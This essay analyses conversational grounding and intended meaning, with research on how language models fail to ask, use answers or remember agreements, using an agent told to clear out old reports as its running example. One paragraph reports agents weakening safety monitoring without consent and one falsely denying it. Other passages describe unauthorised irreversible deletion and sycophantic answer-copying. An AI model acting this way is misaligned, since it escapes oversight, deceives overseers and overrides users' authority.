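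Debbie first says "Yeah. I think so", which answers a plain question about her time. She then asks "You want me to watch him?", which shows that she has also heard a possible request. Chad says "Yeah", and this third turn makes the operative meaning of his question a request for Debbie to watch the boy from 1:30 to 2:30.

With the child standing there, a request to babysit may well have been the most probable reading, and an interpreter that kept only that reading would have reached the same result. But Chad could have wanted an hour to discuss a research paper instead, and Debbie might have been willing to do one and not the other. Chad would then have answered her question with a quick "no". If she had acted on her best guess without asking, she would have set aside the hour to babysit.

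The exchange between Sirl and Michael is harder. Michael is staying at Sirl's place, and one morning they stop outside the bathroom at the same time. Sirl asks what time Michael is leaving. Michael says in about an hour, and asks whether Sirl is in a hurry to leave. Sirl says, "No, no. Just asking." Two seconds later, Sirl is still standing by the door. Michael asks whether he would like to use the bathroom first, and Sirl says, "Yeah, sure, if you don't mind."

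Michael's first reply suggests that he had heard a hint. In the third turn, Sirl denies having hinted, so the public reading at $t_3$ is that he was only asking about the time. Two turns later, he accepts what he seemed to have been hinting at. Elder and Haugh think Sirl was avoiding responsibility for having made a request, not that Michael ever misunderstood him. The third turn lets a person who hints deny having made a request, and Haugh has suggested that this is why people hint.

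The operative meaning of Sirl's question is difficult to determine. Both men acted on the reading that Sirl wanted to go first, but he never admitted that he had meant this, and "if you don't mind" presents the idea as Michael's. They settled who would use the bathroom first, but Sirl could still deny that his question had been a request to do so.

The case is difficult for an interpreter that keeps only one reading at a time. After "Just asking", it would probably have switched to the plain question and walked into the bathroom. Michael seems to have kept the hint in mind as a possible reading, and Sirl's failure to move gave him a reason to return to it. An interpreter that assigns a probability to each reading could do the same, by lowering the probability of a hint after the denial and raising it again after the pause. The exchange is therefore evidence against discarding readings early,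 but not against using probabilities.

Settling a meaning can take longer still. Mike is eating biscuits with Mary, his old music teacher. Mary says that she hasn't got him a plate but there is one in the cupboard if he wants one. He declines, and she asks if he is all right. He asks whether she wants a plate, and she says it would be less messy. He says okay and fetches plates for both of them. Her remark first looked like an offer to Mike, but by the sixth turn they were treating it as a request for two plates. Mary may have wanted them all along, or she may have decided only after Mike declined and she saw the mess. Elder and Haugh conjecture that a hint usually becomes clear enough for the purpose within three to five turns.

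Some readings are never settled. When Chris asks Emma whether she can fix patellar tendonitis with acupuncture, he adds a soft laugh, so he may be asking for information, leading up to a request for treatment, or teasing her. After more than a minute of talk about his condition, he asks for her card, which settles that he wants treatment. Neither of them says whether he was also teasing.

### What the model leaves out

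Elder and Haugh claim that every reading belongs to a particular person at a particular time, and that the readings depend on one another. Chad's "Yeah" confirms a request only because Debbie has just put one into words. Working out each person's reading separately and then adding the results together would therefore be a mistake. They accept that two turns are very often enough in practice, since confirming everything would be tedious. But they treat a two-turn exchange as a shortened form of the three-turn process, and hold that a theory of one or two turns cannot be extended to cover three.

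Much of this is compatible with a probabilistic interpreter. A belief also belongs to one agent at one time, and in Ying and colleagues' model each update depends on what both parties have done so far. The point estimate fits less well, because the hearer fixes it at $t_1$, before the speaker can react.

Elder and Haugh make no claim about what Chad, Sirl or Mary privately intended. Their chain includes $A_{Pv}(t_0)$ because speakers have expectations about how others will take their words, but nobody else can observe those expectations. The speaker's words at $t_3$ are poor evidence of them, since she may have adopted the other person's reading by then. Elder and Haugh avoid the phrase "emergent intention" for the same reason. In their view, the three turns clarify only what others can legitimately take the speaker to mean.

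Deppermann and De Stefani (2024) similarly hold in *Meaning in interaction* that people share meanings for practical purposes, without needing identical contents in their minds. The parties may also agree on a meaning the speaker did not intend, for example because her intention was not yet specific enough.

Like Clark and Schaefer, Elder and Haugh don't say how the hearer arrives at $B_{Pv}(t_1)$. Debbie may have picked the most probable reading, so the three-turn model also doesn't show that hearers avoid choosing the best reading.

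### The old reports in three turns

The model applies readily to the instruction "Clear out the old reports before the audit", which can be read as asking the agent to delete, archive or move the reports. Suppose the agent answers, "I'll put everything from before 2024 in the archive." If the speaker says "Yes, thanks", archiving becomes the operative meaning. If she says "No, I mean the drafts we've replaced", she corrects the agent and introduces a reading that was missing from its list. The agent could not have found that reading by recalculating the probabilities of the three it already had.

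Now suppose that the agent deletes the files without replying. The deletion is its second turn, and she only learns how it understood her when she sees the empty folder. She can still say "No, I meant archive them", just as Annie said that she meant the roads. But Annie's repair worked because the engineer could answer again, whereas the agent can't archive files that are gone. A third position repair is of little help when nobody can undo the hearer's first response.

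The same is true one turn later. If the agent has archived the reports and she asks how much disk space that freed up, it may realise its mistake as Loes did, say "Oh, you wanted them deleted", and delete them once she agrees. If it has deleted them and she asks which archive folder they are in, it learns of its mistake in the same way but cannot undo it.

She might also adopt the agent's proposal. Perhaps she only wanted a tidy folder and had not thought about where the reports should go. When the agent suggests the archive, she says "Fine, do that", although the agent may have steered her towards it by naming only one option. From then on, both treat archiving as what she asked for. Elder and Haugh's model identifies the turn at which archiving became the operative meaning, but leaves open whether she had any intention at $t_0$ that the agent could have got right or wrong.

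## Whether there is an intended meaning to estimate

When the speaker accepts the agent's offer to archive the old reports, the agent has something definite to act on. Whether it has also discovered what she meant depends on what she had in mind when she gave the instruction. There are three main views:

- **The weak thesis:** the speaker has a definite intention before anyone replies, and dialogue is how the hearer finds it.
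- **The middle thesis:** the speaker's intention is often incomplete, and the exchange completes it.
- **The strong thesis:** what the speaker meant just is what the two parties settle between them.

The names show how far each view departs from the idea that a hearer estimates something already in the speaker's mind.

### Grice's speaker meaning

The weak thesis follows Grice, who proposed in 1957 that a person means something by an utterance when she intends it to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. An example in *Joint Meaning* (Carassa and Colombetti, 2009) shows why the recognition matters. Ann wants her neighbour Bob to keep his dog out of her garden, so she walks out with a baseball bat and makes sure he sees her. Bob now has a good reason to call the dog, but Ann hasn't told him anything. If he does nothing, she can put the bat in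 a corner as if that had been her plan, and nobody can accuse her of going back on a threat. If she had shouted a warning, she would have wanted Bob to recognise that she was warning him.

For Grice, the speaker's intention alone determines what she meant. If she wanted the agent to delete the reports, and wanted it to do so because it recognised this wish, then she meant deletion. That remains true even if the agent archives them and she decides not to complain.

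The argmax makes sense on this view. The $i$ in $P(i \mid u, c)$ stands for a fact about the speaker, and her later turns are further evidence about it. The agent's 0.45 for deletion measures its uncertainty about that fact, and the answer "delete" is either right or wrong. The grounding reply then becomes advice to collect more evidence before choosing, which is useful but doesn't show that there is no single best reading. Clark's work partly fits this view, since the grounding criterion that Clark and Brennan use presupposes that the contributor meant something.

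The usual objection is that hearers cannot observe intentions. In *We need to talk about Hearer's Meaning!*, Mosegaard Hansen and Terkourafi (2023) point out that even when a speaker explains what she intended, nobody can independently check her sincerity. They add that people in some cultures may communicate perfectly well without interpreting others' words by guessing at their intentions. But the cultural example would show only that hearers can sometimes manage without attributing intentions. Mosegaard Hansen and Terkourafi accept that speakers usually have intentions, and people often estimate things they can't observe.

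A more serious difficulty is that "the intention" may refer to more than one thing. Haugh (2012), in *On understandings of intention*, separates a communicative intention, which concerns the current utterance, from a higher-order intention, which concerns the speaker's wider plans. He was replying to Wedgwood, who had defended the recognition of intentions as central to communication. Haugh objected that Wedgwood's loose notion of intention combined the different kinds, so that no evidence could count against it. In the example of the old reports, the speaker may have a definite plan to get through the audit but no definite view about where the files should go. The weak thesis would then be true of her plan but not of her instruction.

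### Unfinished intentions

Speakers often leave their meaning open. In *Negotiating What Is Said in the Face of Miscommunication*, Elder quotes a recorded conversation about a couple who may be borrowing too much to buy a house. One speaker worries that Ian is only a tennis coach. The other replies, "if he has good rates, good bank rates, and he's got a steady job", without saying what would follow. The first speaker answers, "That's true."

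The sentence could have ended with "he'll be able to pay the mortgage", "he won't have a problem" or many other phrases. The speaker may not have had any one of them in mind, and asking would have been tedious. Elder describes the possible endings as a set of interchangeable propositions, any of which would do because they all imply that money won't be a problem.

This supports the first half of the middle thesis, that intentions are often incomplete. It gives less support to the second half, that the exchange completes them, because this exchange doesn't. Neither person ever finishes the sentence, and they carry on because they have understood each other well enough for a chat about friends. An exchange probably completes an intention only as far as the purpose requires, and deleting files requires a more complete intention than gossiping does.

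A belief over finished intents misdescribes such a speaker. When the agent gives deletion, archiving and moving probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, it assumes that she has exactly one of them in mind. Suppose instead that it considers which outcomes she would accept:

| What the speaker would accept | Probability |
|---|---|
| Deletion only | 0.40 |
| Archiving only | 0.15 |
| Either archiving or moving | 0.30 |
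| Any of the three | 0.15 |

An agent that insists on finished intents has to divide the last two rows among the options. If it divides them evenly, deletion gets $0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45$, archiving gets $0.15 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.35$, and moving gets $0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20$. These are the original numbers, and deletion comes first. But the probability that she would accept an act $a$ is the total for all the sets $S$ that contain it:

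$$P(\text{accept } a) = \sum_{S \ni a} P(S \mid u, c)$$

This gives 0.55 for deletion, 0.60 for archiving and 0.45 for moving. The figures add up to more than 1 because she can accept more than one outcome. Archiving now comes first, although nothing about the speaker has changed. The original calculation treated her indifference between archiving and moving as uncertainty about which one she wanted, which lowered the figures for both.

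The middle thesis is therefore a good reason to reject the first argmax, but the agent could still take the argmax of the new figures. Even the new figures depend on the assumption that she already has a reaction to each outcome, which may be too strong. Someone who has never thought about where old files go may form a view only when the agent asks.

### Meaning as what the parties settle

Elder also defends something close to the strong thesis. She proposes that "what is said" in a conversation is the proposition that speaker and hearer jointly agree on, even when the speaker first intended something else. Her main example is the waiter who heard Clark's order for English Breakfast tea as Earl Grey.

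Elder makes the proposal more plausible by requiring the hearer's reading to fit the background assumptions that the speaker wants the hearer to use. The waiter's reading contradicted the words "English Breakfast", but Clark had first said "Hot tea, please", and Earl Grey is still hot tea. If the waiter had offered lemonade, Clark would presumably have corrected him. So even in a favourable example, the speaker has a goal before the exchange, and that goal limits what the parties can settle.

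If the strong thesis is true, the agent has nothing to estimate when it first hears "Clear out the old reports". No operative meaning exists yet for $P(i \mid u, c)$ to be about. The agent can still forecast which meaning, $m$, the two of them will settle on, but the forecast depends on its own next move, $a$:

$$P(m \mid u, c, a)$$

If the agent proposes archiving, archiving becomes more likely to be the meaning the agent and the speaker settle on, and the same goes for deletion. The agent could therefore make its forecast come true by asking a leading question, whereas an ordinary estimate doesn't change the thing being estimated.

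The strong thesis also has odd consequences. In another of Elder's examples, a customer who wants to buy a television calls a repair centre by mistake. The representative asks, "Seventeen inch?" The customer takes this as a suggestion and says, "Okay." After a pause, the representative asks whether it is portable. Elder concludes that nothing was "said" from the point of view of the pair, since they never shared a reading of "Seventeen inch?" Yet the representative clearly wanted to know the size of a set he thought the customer owned, which explains both his question and his pause. It is hard to describe what went wrong without referring to his intention.

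The strong thesis also doesn't make every settlement equally good for the speaker. Suppose that she and the agent agree on deletion, and the auditors then ask for the reports. On that thesis, deletion was what her words meant, but she still needed the reports.

### Joint meaning as a commitment

Carassa and Colombetti try to keep both Grice's account and the idea that people construct meaning together. In their main example, Barry asks his employee Evelyn whether she is free tonight, because he wants to invite her to dinner. Evelyn says she is, and that they could spend a couple of hours on the project draft. Barry replies, "Oh, well ... yeah", and they arrange to meet at the office at half past eight.

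Evelyn may have misunderstood Barry, or she may have understood him and steered him away from dinner. Either way, no later remark can change what he originally intended. But the two have clearly negotiated a meaning for his question. Carassa and Colombetti therefore distinguish speaker's meaning, which is the speaker's personal intention, from joint meaning, which is a joint commitment by speaker and hearer that the speaker performed a particular communicative act. The speaker's meaning of Barry's question was about dinner, and its joint meaning was about work.

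Carassa and Colombetti take the notion of joint commitment from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. The parties to a joint commitment have obligations to each other and rights against each other, and neither can cancel it alone. They argue that shared beliefs and intentions aren't enough to explain this. If Evelyn loses the will to work that evening, she can't just stay at home. She ought to call Barry and give him a reason. Two people can both believe something, know that they both believe it, and still act as though it were false, but joint meaning obliges them to act consistently with what they have agreed was said.

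This account fits the agent well. If the speaker says "Fine, do that" when the agent proposes archiving the reports, she gives it permission to archive them, whatever she first intended. If it then deletes them because it estimates that she originally wanted them gone, it does something she never authorised, even if its estimate is correct.

But the speaker's meaning still matters. Carassa and Colombetti note that a commitment can conflict with a person's own wishes, and Barry may spend the evening wishing he were at a restaurant. An agent that looks only at joint meaning could keep getting agreement from a speaker who is too busy or polite to object, without ever giving her what she wants. On this account, there is a real intent for the argmax to estimate, but estimating it correctly doesn't settle what the agent may do.

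### Hearer's meaning

Mosegaard Hansen and Terkourafi give the hearer an even larger role. They argue that the hearer's meaning determines what an utterance does in the world, whether or not the speaker agrees with it. They define hearer's meaning as what the hearer takes, or claims to take, the speaker to have said and implied, plus any further inferences for which others can hold her to account.

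Mosegaard Hansen and Terkourafi list seven sources that hearers draw on to interpret an utterance: the kind of event they think they are in, the usual meanings of the words, the utterance's place in the conversation, who they think the speaker is, their relationship with her, their relationships with third parties, and their assumptions about her intentions. They suspect that the last may be redundant, since hearers must derive any such assumptions from the other six.

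Their evidence comes from a long argument on Twitter. A user they call Mike joins by asking "what on earth is happening in this thread?" Others take offence. Mike explains that the phrase is innocent in England, where he comes from, but Miles, who is Irish, replies that he knows the phrase and that it was not a polite request for clarification. Mike's explanation of what he meant changes nothing, and he eventually suspends his Twitter account.

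The example shows that a hearer's reading can have consequences the speaker neither intended nor can prevent, but not that Miles was right about what Mike meant. Mosegaard Hansen and Terkourafi would answer that meaning consists in practical consequences, a view they take from the philosopher Charles Peirce and admit they assume as a starting point. They also deny that hearers can choose any reading they like, because conventions and the prospect of meeting the speaker again constrain the choice.

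The argument that assumptions about intentions are redundant seems weak. Bayes' rule also derives the probability of an intent from words and context, but the result is useful because it combines the evidence and changes as new evidence arrives.

The account is especially awkward for an agent that carries out instructions. On Twitter, the hearers held the speaker responsible for how they read his words, whereas a person who instructs an agent holds the agent responsible for how it reads hers. If the agent acts on its reading and deletes the reports, she needs to be able to say that it misunderstood. Mosegaard Hansen and Terkourafi themselves cite the philosopher Rebecca Kukla's observation that male employees can undermine a female manager by treating her orders as requests. The men's reading has real effects, but it would be strange to conclude that the manager never meant to give an order.

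### The overhearer experiment

If conversation matters as much as the grounding reply suggests, people who take part in one should understand it better than people who only listen. Schober and Clark tested this in *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* (1989). They used the same kind of repeated card-matching task as the tangram experiment, but added overhearers. The overhearers heard every word and tried to arrange the same cards, but couldn't speak to the director.

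*LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later study that gave the overhearer's role to AI models, summarises the results. The matchers were nearly perfect. Overhearers placed about 80% of the cards correctly in the first round and about 90% by the fourth. Another group, who listened to recordings from the third round onwards, placed only 68–73% correctly, even when they could stop and restart the recording.

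Overhearers who listened from the start heard the same words as the matchers, so the words can't explain the gap. Taking part gave matchers at least two advantages, since they could ask questions and keep the director on a card until they understood it. An overhearer sometimes understood a card only after the pair had moved on. The late overhearers had also missed the first two rounds, in which the pairs worked out their descriptions.

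Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark take the experiment to confirm their collaborative theory of how people refer to things. It does support the claim that taking part improves understanding. But of the three theses, it fits the weak one most directly, because the director had a definite card in mind before anyone spoke. Accuracy only makes sense if there is a right card. If a director and matcher had confidently agreed on the wrong one, their choice would have counted as an error, whereas on the strong thesis their agreement would have settled what the director meant.

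The experiment gives the middle thesis some indirect support. A director who knew which card she wanted often had no settled way of describing it, and the pair developed one together. But the experiment scored the cards, not the descriptions, so it can't show that anyone's intention was incomplete.

The overhearers' results also show how well a hearer can do by estimation alone. In a later experiment, *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues gave 60 people transcripts from other people's matching games, one figure at a time and out of order. They chose the right figure out of twelve 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% by chance. Outsiders can often work out what a pair's invented names refer to. That might be good enough for many instructions, but even the 90% that Schober and Clark's overhearers reached would be poor for permanently deleting files.

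### Taking back an agreement

Suppose that the speaker says "Fine, do that" to archiving, and the next morning says, "That's not what I meant. I wanted them gone."

On the weak thesis, she may be right, because her "Fine" was evidence about her intention and could have been misleading, for instance if she was reading something else at the time. On the middle thesis, she may have only just formed the preference she describes, perhaps after seeing how large the archive is, and sincerely believe she had it yesterday. On the strong thesis, her statement is false if it refers to yesterday, because the two of them settled on archiving then, and she can now only reopen the question.

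The strong thesis seems wrong here. People agree to things they didn't originally mean, and they can truthfully say that they didn't mean them. Carassa and Colombetti have a better account of such cases. Albert tells Barbara that he thinks he will go for a walk, meaning to go alone. She takes this as an invitation and says that she is too busy. "Pity", says Albert. Barbara then changes her mind and offers to come. Albert would now violate a joint commitment by saying that he had meant to go alone, although it would be true.

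Likewise, the speaker can be right about what she meant even though the agent has done nothing wrong. If she confirms that she wants the reports deleted, the agent should now delete them, but it has no reason to conclude that it should have ignored her agreement.

### Misunderstandings that nobody notices

Mosegaard Hansen and Terkourafi borrow a case from the philosopher Christopher Gauker. A asks B, "So you don't want to see *Titanic*?" and B says, "Yes." B means that he does want to see it, but A takes him to mean that he doesn't. B would prefer another film and is only trying to please A, who doesn't want to see *Titanic* either. They go to a different film, both are content, and neither discovers the misunderstanding.

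Mosegaard Hansen and Terkourafi use the case to argue that success in communication depends on how satisfied people are with the results, not on whether the hearer recognises the speaker's intention. The couple's evening was a success, but the story makes sense only because B intended one thing and A understood another. It is therefore better evidence that a speaker's intention can differ from what the hearer understands than that intentions don't matter. The case is a bigger problem for the strong thesis, because A and B each treat a different reading as settled, so they have settled nothing together and don't know it.

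Such cases may be common. Galantucci and Roberts (2014), in *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, asked pairs of students to chat about a cartoon by instant message for 15 minutes. Four times, for 30 seconds each, the software secretly connected them to people who were discussing a different cartoon. Afterwards, each student had to say whether some of the messages had come from somebody else.

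In the first study, 8 of the 19 students whose answers counted hadn't noticed the switch. In the second, where they had a looser topic, 5 of 15 hadn't. Among students in the second study whose chats contained an obvious sign of the switch, 3 of 11 hadn't noticed, so the share who missed it ranged from 27% to 42%, depending on the analysis. The true share may be higher. When Galantucci and Roberts repeated the studies without any switches, 6 of 20 students wrongly said that there had been some, so some of the correct answers were probably guesses.

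The samples were small, and failing to notice a stray message is not the same as misunderstanding an instruction. Still, the results make it risky to treat a smooth conversation as proof of shared understanding. Four judges who later read the transcripts, knowing what to look for, sorted most of them correctly. They misclassified 1 of the 20 switched transcripts from the first study and 4 of the 20 from the second. An agent might also catch a misunderstanding by rereading a conversation it took part in and looking for one.

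### When the speaker cannot be reached

A woman leaves money in her will to "the village school". When she dies, the village has two schools, and her executor can't ask her which one she meant.

Suppose first that both schools existed when she signed the will, and that she had in mind the one where she used to teach. The weak thesis is then true, although no dialogue is possible. Her letters are evidence of what she meant, and an executor who estimates the most probable reading from them acts sensibly. The strong thesis gives the wrong result, because she meant one of the schools whether or not anybody settles the matter with her. If the schools agree to share the money, that settles who gets it but not what she meant. Carassa and Colombetti accept this kind of case, and say that a message in a bottle has speaker's meaning but no joint meaning.

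A defender of the strong thesis could reply that the testator did have an exchange, with the lawyer who drafted the will. The executor would then resemble one of Schober and Clark's late overhearers, trying to recover what two other people had established. This reply is fair if the lawyer asked her which school she meant.

Now suppose there was only one school when she signed, and years later it split into two without her knowledge. She had no intention about which half should benefit, and neither did the lawyer. An executor who assigns a 0.6 probability that she meant the northern half is estimating something that never existed. The executor can still ask what she would have wanted had she known, and her letters may help answer that, but it is a different question from what she meant. The middle thesis describes her intention correctly, except that no exchange can now complete it.

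An agent working alone for hours meets both kinds of case. Suppose the speaker tells it to clear out the old reports and goes to bed. At midnight it finds a checklist from the auditors that cites twelve of those reports. If she agreed last month that "clear out" means "archive", the agent can still rely on that agreement for the other reports while she sleeps. But if she has never seen the checklist, she has no intention about the twelve reports it cites. The agent should then work out which outcomes she would accept if she knew about the checklist, rather than which of three fully formed intentions she had at bedtime.

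The agent may also be able to keep the exchange open. It could archive the other reports, leave the twelve where they are, and write her a note explaining why. She can then correct it in the morning, and the conversation resumes after eight hours. This works only if the decision can wait. If the company's storage contract ends at midnight and any files left in the folder will be lost, leaving them there is also a choice. The agent then has to act on its own estimate of what she would accept, and if it picks the option with the highest estimate, it is taking an argmax again.

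## Whether language models establish common ground with their users

An agent that can still reach the speaker doesn't have to rely on its own estimate of what she would accept, because it can ask her. The grounding reply assumes that it will ask, and that it will use and remember the answer. Researchers have been testing since 2023 whether language models do this, and they have found three kinds of failure. In the case of "Clear out the old reports before the audit", they would look like this:

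- **Presuming common ground:** the agent deletes the reports without checking that this is what the speaker meant.
- **Asking without using the answer:** the agent asks whether it should archive them, she says yes, and it deletes them anyway.
- **Losing what was agreed:** the agent archives these reports, but a month later it deletes the next batch, although she had agreed with it that "clear out" means "archive".

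Asking more questions would only help with presumption.

### Presuming common ground

The earliest measurements come from models that have long been superseded. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 100 conversations each from collections of emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. They gave GPT-3.5 each conversation up to the point where the human supporter, teacher or persuader had spoken, and had it write the next message instead. They used GPT-4 to label three kinds of grounding act in the human and GPT-3.5 messages: clarification questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements.

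The model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. In the emotional support conversations, people asked for clarification in about 3% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 never did. The figure for acknowledgements probably exaggerates the gap, because a message counted only if it only acknowledged what the other person had said. A reply that began "I understand" and then gave advice didn't count. But follow-up questions, which don't have this problem, were also 64% less frequent.

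Simulated replies can't show how real users react, so Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied logs from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. They compared these logs with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person plays the assistant. Users of the models asked for clarification in 6% of their turns, and the models did so in 2% of theirs. Users also asked almost 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models did.

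This comparison is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because users and assistants have different jobs. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns. The bigger difference is that people talking to a model corrected it in 18% of their turns, compared with 3% for people talking to a human assistant. The models also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Some of this may be because people brought different requests to the models.

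Misunderstandings also tended to persist. In WildChat, a user's turn had a 12% chance of dealing with a misunderstanding at the start of a conversation, but a 30% chance if the user's previous turn had dealt with one. These users relied on third position repair, which comes too late if an agent has already deleted the files.

The same team built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. A model trained on the logs predicted how each user would continue, and the prediction determined whether the ideal reply was a clarification question, a follow-up question or a plain answer. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time when one was. All seven models have since been superseded, and some of the test items are debatable. It is hard to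 give a useful answer to "I need to remove a heart" without asking what kind of heart, but RIFTS also requires a clarification question in reply to "What causes tailbone pain?", where a list of common causes would be a reasonable start.

A model's failure to ask for missing information matters less if the user supplies it anyway and the model uses it. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one problem, the model must work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers one at a time in later turns.

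Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 such conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, from writing code to summarising documents. Scores were on average 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. Models that received all the pieces in a single message did 95% as well as with the original instruction, so the wording of the pieces didn't cause the drop. The models' best runs became only slightly worse, but the gap between the best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled. The models included GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded.

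The models tended to offer a full solution too early, filling in the missing details with assumptions, and kept relying on it after the user had given the real details. The maximisation critique predicts this kind of failure for an interpreter that keeps a single reading, although nothing in the experiment shows that the models ranked readings by probability. The receptionist Loes recovered from her mistake about the calendar by going back over Marty's words. The models' context still contained the user's words, but it also contained their own wrong answers. When a final message repeated everything the user had said, GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59 to 77, still well below the 93 it scored with complete instructions.

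In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same design on five models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The size of the drop depended on the model and the task, and models that did better on complete instructions weren't necessarily more robust when the instructions arrived in pieces. To test whether the models' own replies caused the drop, Li and colleagues took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

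They also took 237 conversations in which splitting the instruction had clearly lowered the score, and replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. Each conversation had about six replies to try, so this figure overstates how often any particular reply was at fault. A model's early assumptions seem to harm the result in some conversations but not in many others.

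Presumption is more serious when an agent can act on it. According to ABC News, OpenAI described two cases in October 2026 in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, though nobody had agreed to this. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, which misreading the instruction alone wouldn't explain. OpenAI said the agents might just have been too persistent, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

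### Asking without using the answer

A question contributes to grounding only if the answer can change what the agent does next. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) examined this in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, using a version of the tangram experiment with pictures of baskets. In each of four rounds, a director described 12 baskets in order, and a matcher had to pick them out from a set of 16. The partners could type as much as they liked. A person or GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since superseded, could play either role.

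| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Average change in accuracy per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | +4.0 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | −1.1 points (not significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | −15.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | −5.3 points |

Pairs of people started at about 80% accuracy and passed 90% by the fourth round, using fewer words each time. Pairs of models started at 92%, so GPT-5.2 could describe and recognise the baskets well. But it didn't build on descriptions that had worked. As director, it added new details to them, and it sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order.

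The prompt suggested that the model confirm its understanding when necessary, and in some sessions the model ended every turn with a confirmation question. Sometimes the director corrected a mistake in reply, and the model still placed the wrong basket. The model also often accepted a description by repeating all of it, where a person would have typed "got it". Traum had pointed out that repeating words shows only that the hearer received them, and the model's repetitions are a good example. When the model was the director, some human matchers asked it for clarification at first but gave up when it didn't help.

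Zeng and colleagues had turned off GPT-5.2's step-by-step reasoning to keep the pauses short, which seems to have affected accuracy. In a small follow-up, pairs of models with a medium amount of reasoning scored 92% in both the first and the last round. Zeng and colleagues saw no sign of common ground in this, since accuracy didn't rise steadily. But a pair that already gets 11 baskets out of 12 right has little room to improve, and they ran each follow-up condition at most twice. The models' descriptions are better evidence for their view, because they stayed long and repetitive even with reasoning turned on.

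In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1. One partner could see a target pattern of four pieces, and the other had to build it from a set of 24. The same four pieces returned in each of four puzzles, so the partners had a chance to agree on names for them, but their accuracy did not improve.

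In half of the pairs, the partner giving instructions couldn't see the other's board. Two people would normally ask and correct each other more to make up for this, but here both the people and the model did so less. This may be because questions and corrections often didn't help. In the logs, one participant asked the model "is that right?", and it replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next piece. Another told it to rotate a striped piece by 90 degrees, and had to give the same correction again in the next puzzle. People ended up adapting to the model, and some started calling the pieces by the identifiers it used to move them, such as "ID16".

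An agent that doesn't use people's answers may also end up with less evidence that anything is wrong, because people who find that their corrections have no effect may stop making them.

Success at a task also does not prove that the partners have grounded anything. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) had copies of three models, all now superseded, play a game with each other in which the partners work out which pictures they have in common. GPT-4.1 scored 15.0 out of 18, close to the human average of 16.6, although it used more than twice as many words as humans in a fifth as many turns. Part of its score came from copying its partner's answers, a kind of sycophancy that raised the score whenever both partners had the same right answers.

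### Losing what was agreed

People often refer back to things they have already established in a conversation, and an agent has to work out what they mean. Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues (2026), in *Frame of Reference*, wrote 400 questions about recorded conversations. The questions identify things indirectly, such as by asking for the colour of the sofa in "the second house that I visited". People answered 87.5% correctly. Five small open-weight models, all now dated, never exceeded 58% on any type of question, even when given the full conversation. Giving one of them a summary instead usually lowered its score further, though training on artificial dialogues helped.

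An agent can also remember a proposal exactly but forget that nobody agreed to it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, studied this in personal agents, which keep notes about a user between conversations. In one of their examples, an agent offers to decline future sales pitches without checking with the user each time. In one version the user accepts, and in the other she moves on without responding. When a new pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it if she accepted the offer and ask her if she didn't. The agent scores a point only if it does the right thing in both versions, so one that always acts or always asks gets nothing.

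Chen and colleagues wrote 160 scenarios of this kind and placed them in histories of 18 conversations spanning several months. They tested four small models from 2026 (GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Flash) with several memory systems. No combination got more than 23% of the pairs right. Even when the models could read the entire history, they scored between 3% and 14%. They did somewhat better, though still poorly, when the user had accepted a proposal only for certain situations. The best score for acting inside those limits and asking outside them was 43%.

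Agents that remembered more sometimes did worse. When Chen and colleagues added the text of the assistant's proposals to the notes of one system, the share of ignored proposals that the agent carried out rose from 26% to 53%. The researchers also examined the notes of two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When these agents kept an ignored proposal, they recorded it as confirmed information or as a fact about the user 86–100% of the time.

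Suppose the agent once suggested deleting old reports every quarter, and the speaker changed the subject. If the agent recorded this in its notes as "user wants old reports deleted every quarter", it will start from a prior close to 1 for deletion the next time she says "clear out", even though its only evidence is its own suggestion. It would then delete the files even if it handled the probabilities perfectly from that point on.

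A user who moves on after a proposal may have understood it without agreeing to it, even if silence can be a form of acceptance, as it was in Stalnaker's early account of assertion. Standing permission to act without asking also calls for a stricter grounding criterion than a passing remark does.

Real conversations are less clear-cut than these scenarios. Chen and colleagues estimate that WildChat users accept 41% of assistants' proposals implicitly and don't take up another 24%. The agents they tested responded to these two cases in much the same way. An agent could avoid this problem by requiring an explicit "yes" every time, but it would then interrupt users about many proposals they had already accepted.

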